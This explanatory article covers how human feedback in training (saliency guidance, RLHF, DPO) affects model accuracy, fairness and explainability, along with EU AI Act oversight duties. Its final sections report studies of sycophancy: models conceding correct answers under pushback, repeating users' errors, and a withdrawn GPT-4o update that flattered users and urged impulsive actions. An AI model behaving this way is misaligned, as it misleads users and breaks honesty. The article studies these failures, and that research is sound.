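# How human feedback during training affects a model's performance, fairness and explainability

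## What human feedback is and how its effects are measured

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgement beyond an example's label that a person supplies while a model is training. It can be an outline around the relevant part of an X-ray, a highlighted phrase, a correction, a score, or a choice between two answers. Researchers have used it to train image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents and robots. The public knows the idea mainly through ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced the chatbot in 2022, it said it had trained it using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

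*Human-in-the-loop*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Zelikman, 2023), lists performance, fairness and explainability among the reasons for adding human feedback. It ties performance to what people expect of the model's behaviour, fairness to what a society values, and explainability to what people consider a good reason. Researchers disagree about how far feedback improves any of these. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because "feedback", "fair" and "explainable" can each mean several things.

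### From labels to richer judgements

In ordinary supervised training, the developer starts with a dataset D of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its label, such as "cow". A loss function L turns each prediction into a number that is larger for worse errors. Training then searches for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that make the total loss as small as possible:

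θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over every (x, y) in D

The formula doesn't account for why a classifier gives an answer. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, a classifier that detects grass can reach the same loss as one that detects cows. Grass is then a spurious feature, which means that it occurs with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. *Taking Training Seriously* (Coglianese and Crum, 2024) gives this as a motive for involving people, because a standard image classifier minimises its error without being told where in the image to look.

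More detailed feedback can supply some of the information that a plain label leaves out. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, which is a plain label, write in 35, or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. The remark about carrying identifies the faulty step, so it can also help the pupil with other sums.

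Five kinds of feedback account for most of the research:

- Marked regions: a radiologist outlines the patch of an X-ray that shows the fracture.
- Rationales: a reader highlights "dull and far too long" as the reason for labelling a film review negative.
- Corrections of decisions: a member of the public reads a refused loan application, thinks the refusal unfair and changes it to an approval.
- Live scores: a trainer watches an agent play a game and presses one key after a good move and another after a bad one.
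- Preference comparisons: a rater, meaning a person who supplies feedback for training, reads two summaries of the same article and picks the better.

Types of feedback differ in how much they convey. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show whether the rater cared about accuracy, length or tone. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Metz, Lindner and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and concluded that pairwise comparison, the usual form for language models, gives people a very limited way to express themselves. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which also tests ratings from 1 to 10, researchers favour comparisons partly because they assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

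Feedback on single examples and feedback about a whole domain also have different strengths and weaknesses. Zelikman notes that a judgement on one X-ray is precise and easy to train on, but the model has to infer the rule behind it and may infer a spurious one. A general statement about which regions matter is clearer but harder to turn into a change in the model.

### Where feedback enters a classifier

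Human-guided training means incorporating such judgements through the data, the model's architecture or the loss function. Coglianese and Crum give an example of each.

The simplest change is to the data. Boyd and colleagues asked people to mark the important regions of images, then blurred the rest. Blurring also makes the training images harder to memorise, regardless of who chose the regions. It is therefore a form of regularisation, meaning anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. An experimenter has to separate this effect from the effect of the human judgement.

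Some methods build the guidance into the model's architecture. Linsley and colleagues designed an attention block, which weights some parts of an image more than others, and guided it with saliency maps from people. A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered to a decision; a person can draw one, or a program can compute one from a model. Zelikman describes another design, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named features, such as a bone spur in an X-ray, and bases its final answer on them. If the model predicts a spur that is not there, a doctor can overwrite that feature.

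The loss function can take a second penalty, for instance for disagreement between the model's saliency map and a person's:

total loss = classification loss + λ × human-guidance loss

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Coglianese and Crum consider adding this term less invasive than changing the model's architecture, because it works with many kinds of model and requires little computation, while an architectural change often suits only one kind.

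### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A request for a poem or for advice has no single correct answer against which to compute a loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns a scoring function from people's judgements and then trains the model to score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early related method, TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions live, one after another. A reward model learned to predict the scores, and the agent learned its behaviour from that model. The standard method for language models uses preference comparisons and has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this method with OpenAI's InstructGPT model.

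The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a base model further on example answers, using the same loss as in its original training. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of the example answers, and its SFT dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.

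Next comes the reward model, a second model that gives each output a score. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, over 33,000 prompts. To get from choices to scores, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

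where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs, which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The same idea applies to other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a correction as a comparison in which the improved course of action is preferred to the one the agent took. However, Bradley-Terry puts every answer on a single scale and has no term for who is judging, so it treats a real difference of opinion as noise. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

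The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the SFT model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The number β sets the penalty's strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from converging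 on one high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). The proof is short. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(new/old). Moving r inside the logarithm gives −β times the average of log(new / (old × exp(r/β))). Dividing old × exp(r/β) by its total, Z, makes it a proper probability distribution, so the objective becomes −β times the KL divergence between the new model and that distribution, plus β log Z, which the new model cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best new model is that distribution.

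For example, suppose the starting model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and B's reward is higher by 1. The optimal model then gives B 23% of the time when β = 1, 45% when β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1.

Under this formula, an answer with zero probability in the starting model keeps zero probability, so at this optimum RLHF only reweights what the model could already produce. If the reward model scores two answers equally, their relative probability does not change, so a bias that raters neither reward nor penalise will remain. Errors in the reward have an exponential effect on an answer's odds. With β = 0.1, overrating an answer by half a point multiplies its odds by about 148.

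Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice, so developers approach the optimum by gradual updates. OpenAI made these updates with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rearranged the solution to express the reward through the new and old probabilities, then substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z cancels because both answers share a prompt, so the developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

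RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes current practice as a mixture of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, with AI models supplying many of the comparisons that people used to make. A recent chatbot's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what human feedback does by itself. Experiments that change only the feedback provide much better evidence.

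### Performance, fairness and explainability as measurements

For a classifier, performance usually means accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, or AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

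Test results depend heavily on the data used. New photographs from the same source as the training set tend to share its spurious features, so the grass detector will do well on them but fail on a cow on a beach. Testing whether feedback corrects such errors therefore requires unfamiliar data. Learning agents are usually measured by the reward they collect or the share of tasks they complete, and language models often by the share of test questions they answer correctly. How often raters prefer a model's output measures their approval, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

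Fairness has several competing definitions. Group fairness means that a chosen statistic is equal across groups of people. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions, while equalised odds requires equal error rates. For loans, equalised odds means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, and people who would default also have the same chance in each group. The invented figures below show two lending rules applied to 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A would repay, compared with 30 in group B.

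| Rule | Group | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56% |
| First | B | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 38% |
| Second | A | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56% |
| Second | B | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 70 (37%) | 56% |

The first rule satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity by 18 points. The second approves 18 more people in group B, which achieves parity but violates equalised odds. Under equalised odds, the gap in approval rates between the groups equals the gap in their repayment rates (here 0.3) times the difference between the approval rates for repayers and defaulters (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). A rule can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers.

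Individual fairness compares people rather than groups, and requires similar treatment for people who are similar in the respects that matter. A lender that satisfies the second rule by lowering its standard for group B will treat some applicants with identical finances differently, which violates individual fairness if finances are what matters. Deciding what matters is a moral judgement that the mathematics doesn't settle. A report that feedback made a model "fairer" is hard to interpret unless it names the definition of fairness it used.

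Explainability also covers two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or if it matches the one they would give. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's output. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia by recognising a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful saliency map would highlight the tag, though a doctor would find a map that highlights the lungs more plausible. Researchers test plausibility by asking people, or by measuring the overlap between the model's map and one that a person drew. To test faithfulness, they have to intervene, for example by covering the highlighted region and checking whether the output changes.

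Metz and colleagues note that an accurate account of a model's behaviour often needs simplifying before people can follow it, which makes it less accurate. Computed saliency maps can also be unfaithful to the model. Coglianese and Crum cite work by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues in which simple preprocessing of the data distorted the maps.

These quantities depend on different facts, so none of them can be used to measure another. Accuracy is calculated over all applicants together. In the lending example, the first rule is correct for 80% of applicants in each group. If a developer raised that to 90% in group A alone, overall accuracy would rise, but the rule would no longer satisfy equalised odds. Two classifiers can also make identical predictions for every applicant, and so have identical accuracy and fairness, while one comes with a true explanation of how it works and the other with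 an invented one.

InstructGPT is an example of such a split. Ouyang and colleagues report that, at the largest model size, raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the base model, in 85% of comparisons. It showed no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias, and RLHF lowered scores on several tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in made those losses much smaller. A single mechanism might still improve two outcomes at once, as when a classifier stops relying on a spurious feature that is also correlated with race, but showing this requires measuring each outcome separately.

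## The case that human guidance improves all three, and the case that it can be replaced

Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that human-guided training can improve accuracy, fairness and explainability together. They want developers of high-stakes AI, such as tools that help doctors classify cancers, to rely on it more than on training from data alone. The opposing view is that developers can get most of the benefit without asking people, and often more cheaply.

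### What experts could add

A model that learns only from data builds its own solution to a task, so it can handle problems for which nobody could write rules, but it is hard to see which patterns it has picked up. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects anomalies in chest X-rays by using the timestamps in the corners of the scans. Radiologists know that the timestamps are irrelevant, but the label "abnormal" doesn't convey this. Adding a record of where radiologists look, such as eye-tracking data, can steer the model towards the chest.

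If that works, accuracy should hold up at a hospital that prints its timestamps differently, and a saliency map should highlight tissue that a doctor can examine. The link to fairness is weaker. The abstract of the 2024 paper names fairness as a benefit, but the paper reports no experiment on it and doesn't explain how marks on an image would change error rates between groups. Dropping a spurious feature correlated with race might help, but the 2025 article points out that banning racial variables fails when a model can learn the same discrimination from zip codes. An expert choosing relevant features would face a similar problem, because a zip code can be useful for prediction and still stand in for race.

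The 2024 paper contains no experiments on the other two outcomes either. It cites three studies, all on images, for its claim that guidance improves performance. Boyd, Bowyer, Czajka and colleagues wrote two of them, including the one that introduced CYBORG, a method that penalises a model when its saliency map differs from a person's. Crum has published with the same group. This is a narrow base for a recommendation about high-stakes AI in general, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

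Coglianese and Crum also argue that timing matters, because training is arguably the only stage at which people can influence what a model teaches itself. There is no later chance to guide a finished system that acts alone, and a person who supervises one may not help much. They cite a study of antidepressant choice as a case in which combining clinicians with AI recommendations lowered performance. The 2025 article describes a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her but could not classify her. The human driver, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

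### The limits they concede

The first limit is the work of supplying the extra information for each training example, which developers may skimp on. Training only on expert-annotated examples can also shrink the dataset so much that the model becomes less useful.

Experts make mistakes as well. If a radiologist marks the wrong patch, the model will tend to make the same error on similar scans, and an investigator may struggle to tell whether the error came from the radiologist or the model. Human ability can also limit a model's performance. Once a model outperforms radiologists, knowing where they look may not improve it further.

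Their last concession concerns saliency maps, on which many guided methods depend. Besides the work on preprocessing by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, they cite Adebayo and colleagues, who randomised the layers of trained models and found that some kinds of saliency map barely changed. A map that stays nearly the same when what the model learned is erased can't faithfully explain what it learned. Training such a map to match a doctor's could therefore improve the map without changing how the model reaches its diagnosis.

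By 2025 the recommendation was more cautious. Coglianese and Crum now favoured regulatory "leashes", rules that make firms identify and manage their own risks, over fixed "guardrails" that prescribe a design. Under a leash, a firm would have to consider guided training and explain its decision, but could decide against it. They note that guidance doesn't always work and that nobody knows how many annotations are enough. They consider it most promising where safety or rights are at stake, where experts have distinctive insight, where outputs must match expert judgement, or where training examples are scarce. Ordinary regularisation also helps most when data are scarce, so success in that last case would not show that the experts' knowledge was responsible.

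### Does the law require guided training?

Before the European Union adopted its AI Act, Coglianese and Crum predicted that it would push developers towards guided training by requiring human oversight in the training of certain high-risk systems, meaning systems that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. They relied on a draft of Article 14, which said that oversight could be "built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system" before sale. They took "built" to include training the model.

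The rest of the article doesn't support that reading. Its opening paragraph requires developers to design systems that people can oversee while the systems are in use. That paragraph was already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, and *Article 14* in the Commission's current text keeps it, along with the phrase about building measures in. The article then lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A developer can add a stop button and a clear display to a model trained entirely on data. The article even lets the provider meet the requirement solely through measures that the organisation using the system carries out.

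*Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's preamble, helps clarify what "built in" means by mentioning operational constraints that the system cannot override. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this idea to a 2020 Commission White Paper, which counted limits set at the design stage as oversight. One example was a limit that makes the system hand a decision to a person. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), a chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly treats the final Article 14 as a duty to build in the conditions for effective oversight. The chapter also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

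Guided training could still help a firm comply, for example by making outputs easier to interpret. *Article 10* in the European Commission's text provides a firmer legal basis for attention to training. It requires appropriate practices for annotation and labelling, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias. But these requirements apply to the training datasets, and a developer can meet them without asking any expert to mark what matters in an example.

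None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, every rule would have applied by August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

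For the American part of the legal argument, Coglianese and Crum cited Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which called for "careful oversight" of AI development. Their 2025 article notes that the order never directly bound AI firms and that President Trump has rescinded it.

The case for guided training therefore depends on its results. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese explains that regulators might require a process instead of a result because nobody has yet defined outcomes such as fairness and explainability precisely enough to test them across all AI systems. He also warns that required processes can become mere paperwork. That warning applies to the 2024 paper's suggestion that well-documented human guidance could speed up regulatory approval or even earn exemptions. Such a policy would reward firms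 for employing annotators even if their guidance didn't improve the model.

### Why the human part might be replaceable

Guidance adds both an expert's knowledge and a constraint to training, and the constraint alone could improve accuracy, as with the blurred images.

This is most plausible when the spurious features are accidents of a small dataset. In a random sample of n images, a feature unrelated to the label will still correlate with it, typically by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 images and 0.01 for 10,000. An image model can combine thousands of such features to fit its training data almost perfectly. Regularisation makes this harder, and so does collecting more images from the same source, which shrinks the accidental correlations.

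The cows on grass are a different problem, as a toy classifier shows. Let its score be

score = a × cow + b × grass

where "cow" and "grass" are 1 if present in the photograph and 0 if absent. Suppose that every training photograph shows either a cow on grass, with a target score of 1, or neither, with a target of 0. Any weights with a + b = 1 then fit perfectly, and a million more photographs of the same kind would not change that. A standard regulariser, which prefers small weights by penalising a² + b², settles on about a = b = 0.5. It gives a cow on a beach and an empty meadow the same score. If a person says that grass doesn't matter and the developer penalises only b, the result is a = 1 and b = 0, which is right for both.

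Here the content of the judgement matters, because a penalty on a feature chosen at random would fall on the cow half the time. But one labelled photograph of a cow on a beach would also force a to be 1, and so b to be 0. Data can therefore replace the person's knowledge in this case too, if the developer can find the right data. That may be easy for cows but impossible for a rare disease that only one hospital treats.

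Automatic annotation is another substitute. Coglianese and Crum cite a paper by Crum, Boyd and colleagues on "leveraging limited human salience data into unlimited saliency-based training". They also cite Ismail and colleagues as evidence that saliency-based training works beyond images, on text and time series. Ismail's method hides the features to which the model's output is least sensitive and trains the model to give the same answer without them, so it uses no human marks. Its success is evidence for using saliency in training, but also evidence that people aren't needed to supply it.

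Coglianese and Crum's discussion of the human ceiling also lends some support to the view that human guidance can be replaced. They suggest that a model which has surpassed its experts might still benefit from the experts' reaction times, because these have been shown to "regularize model output". A reaction time may show how difficult a scan is, but it doesn't identify the relevant part of the scan. A program could also estimate difficulty, for example from how often several models disagree.

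For language models, the cheapest substitute for human feedback is often an automatic check, though this doesn't work for poems or advice. A program can run code against tests or compare an arithmetic answer with the known result, and it can do so millions of times. Unlike human raters, it doesn't get tired and can't be swayed by flattery.

The case for replacing human guidance is strongest for accuracy, where the target is usually known, and harder to make for fairness. Once a developer has chosen demographic parity, a program can measure the gap in approval rates and training can penalise it without raters. But people still have to decide whether parity is the right standard, and which applicants count as similar for individual fairness. Even automatic annotation may depend on people indirectly. A program trained on radiologists' marks saves the radiologists time but still uses their knowledge.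 "Replaceable" can therefore mean either that a developer needs fewer human judgements or that those judgements add nothing, and evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second.

### Observations that would separate the two views

Comparing a guided model with an unguided one cannot settle the dispute, since the guided model could do better under either view. The useful experiments change the content of the constraint without removing it, or change how the developer spends a fixed budget.

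| Experiment | Expected result if experts' knowledge does the work | Expected result if it is replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Swap people's marks for random marks of the same size | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Mark regions known to be irrelevant | Accuracy falls, perhaps below that of the unguided model | Accuracy stays close to that of the guided model |
| Add many more examples from the same source | Guidance still helps on unfamiliar data | The benefit of guidance shrinks towards zero |
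| Spend the annotation budget on varied data or automatic checks | The guided model stays ahead | The guided model draws level or falls behind |

The first two experiments test whether the gain comes from regularisation, and some researchers have already tried random cues. The last tests the claim about cost, which could be true even if the experts' marks contain real knowledge. All four need unfamiliar test data, where the spurious feature no longer correlates with the right answer.

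Researchers can apply the same controls to fairness and explanations, but the choice of measure matters more. They have to specify the fairness criterion before the experiment. For explanations, overlap with a person's saliency map is a poor test of a method such as CYBORG, because its loss function directly rewards that overlap. A better comparison would apply the covering test for faithfulness to both the guided model and one trained with random marks.

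## The case that models learn what people approve of

Preference training scores a model's answer by predicting what raters would choose, without checking whether the answer is true. Even perfect training therefore guarantees only an answer that raters approve of. Often that is also the correct answer. But if raters share the user's mistake or can't check a confident claim, the model learns to give the answer they approve of even when it is wrong. On this view, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 partly measures how well it had learned its raters' tastes.

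The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra raised the worry that models learn what people approve of in a 2021 essay. Most of the evidence since then concerns sycophancy, or agreement at the expense of accuracy. A model that agrees with a user who says Canberra is the capital of Australia is not being sycophantic, because the user is right. A test for sycophancy therefore needs either a user who is wrong or a comparison of the model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion.

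### The early studies

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large tests of whether models agree with users in 2022. An imaginary user described their background and beliefs, then asked for the model's opinion. The researchers suspected that flaws in human preferences caused the agreement they saw, but their own measurements gave this little support. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that, in those measurements, large models already agreed with users before any RLHF, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency.

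Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error, though they could name the right poet when asked.

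All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, but they had also gone through pretraining and SFT, so the cause couldn't be identified from these results. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined the raters' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the chance that raters chose an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. However, no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also raised it.

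The scores from the reward model behind Claude 2 were similarly mixed. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

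The effect of optimising against this reward model depended on the method. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly tailored its feedback to the user and repeated wrong attributions of poems. When the researchers instead sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, wrong attributions became less common. So a reward model that somewhat favours agreement doesn't necessarily make every kind of sycophancy worse.

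### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

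User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. In a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it gave the users' feedback more weight than the testers'.

The episode is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of those changes. If the main reward signal did restrain sycophancy, training on a reward can also reduce it.

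### How a small preference becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what determines the direction. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF problem, new = old × exp(r/β) / Z. Here β is still the KL penalty's weight, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Their paper uses β for the inverse of that weight.

Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them, let w = exp(r/β), and let E stand for an average over the starting model's answers. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so Z = E[w]. The new model's rate of agreement is then E[A·w] / E[w], while the old rate was E[A]. Subtracting gives

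new rate − old rate = (E[A·w] − E[A]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / Z

The numerator is the covariance between agreement and weight, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have above-average weights. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls. Since every average is over the starting model's answers, a developer could in principle estimate the drift before training by sampling answers and scoring them.

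A simpler version holds when optimisation is weak, which means that β is large compared with the differences in reward. In that case exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, and Z is close to 1, so

change in agreement ≈ Cov(A, r) / β

Suppose the starting model agrees with probability p, and let r₁ and r₀ be the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Then E[A·r] = p·r₁ and E[r] = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, which gives

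Cov(A, r) = p·r₁ − p·(p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Under weak optimisation, then, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Suppose also that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds rise from 30 to 70 to 45 to 70, so the model agrees about 39% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58 and the model agrees about 96% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in 40% of comparisons.

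The table adds the opposite case, in which raters prefer the agreeing answer only 40% of the time.

| β | Agreement when raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time | Agreement when they prefer it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.7% |

The weak-optimisation formula works well for the 60% case at β = 1, where it gives 38.5%. At β = 0.1 it gives an impossible 115%, so conclusions drawn from it need care. Under strong optimisation, amplification can be large even when the starting model is confident of the right answer. If the model starts by agreeing only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises agreement to just 1.5% at β = 1, but to 37% at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues suggest that amplification effectively disappears for such a model because p(1 − p) is close to zero, but this reasoning relies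 on the weak-optimisation formula.

Shapira and colleagues warn that average rewards can also mislead. Suppose that corrections all score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the rest score 1. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, and mild training (β = 1) reduces agreement from 30% to 26%. Stronger training (β = 0.2) gives much more weight to the few high-scoring answers, and agreement rises to 86%. A developer who checked only the averages, or only mild training, would miss this increase.

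### How often raters favour agreement

Raters might choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Stereotypes that raters share could enter the reward in the same way. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because that person is especially likely to hold the mistaken belief.

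To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the formula predicts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what an ordinary starting model would have produced.

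Raters also tend to favour the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three datasets of human judgements. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries.

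Even these small gaps could matter. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Anthropic's dataset, close to the 60% in the worked example. The comparison is limited, though, because many users in the dataset were right, and the preference for agreement was often strongest in those cases. For false or unjustified claims about moral and personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters don't have a general preference for flattery, and that the result depends on which claims they see and how researchers ask for their judgement.

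### Does sycophancy begin with preference training?

If approval were the main source of sycophancy, most of it should appear during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running three sycophancy tests on each of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

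People disagree partly because "sycophancy" refers to more than one behaviour. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's wrong answer, every base model shifted towards it, and shifted further if the answer was attributed to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Pretraining is enough to produce this behaviour, presumably because experts quoted in ordinary text are often right.

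The tendency to give way when a user objects had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every model with further training gave them up more often. The tendency was already present after SFT, so even this didn't begin with preference comparisons. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

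Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect from OLMo 3's preference training. They asked questions that the model answered correctly, then had a simulated user insist that the answer was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage, using mathematical and medical questions, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

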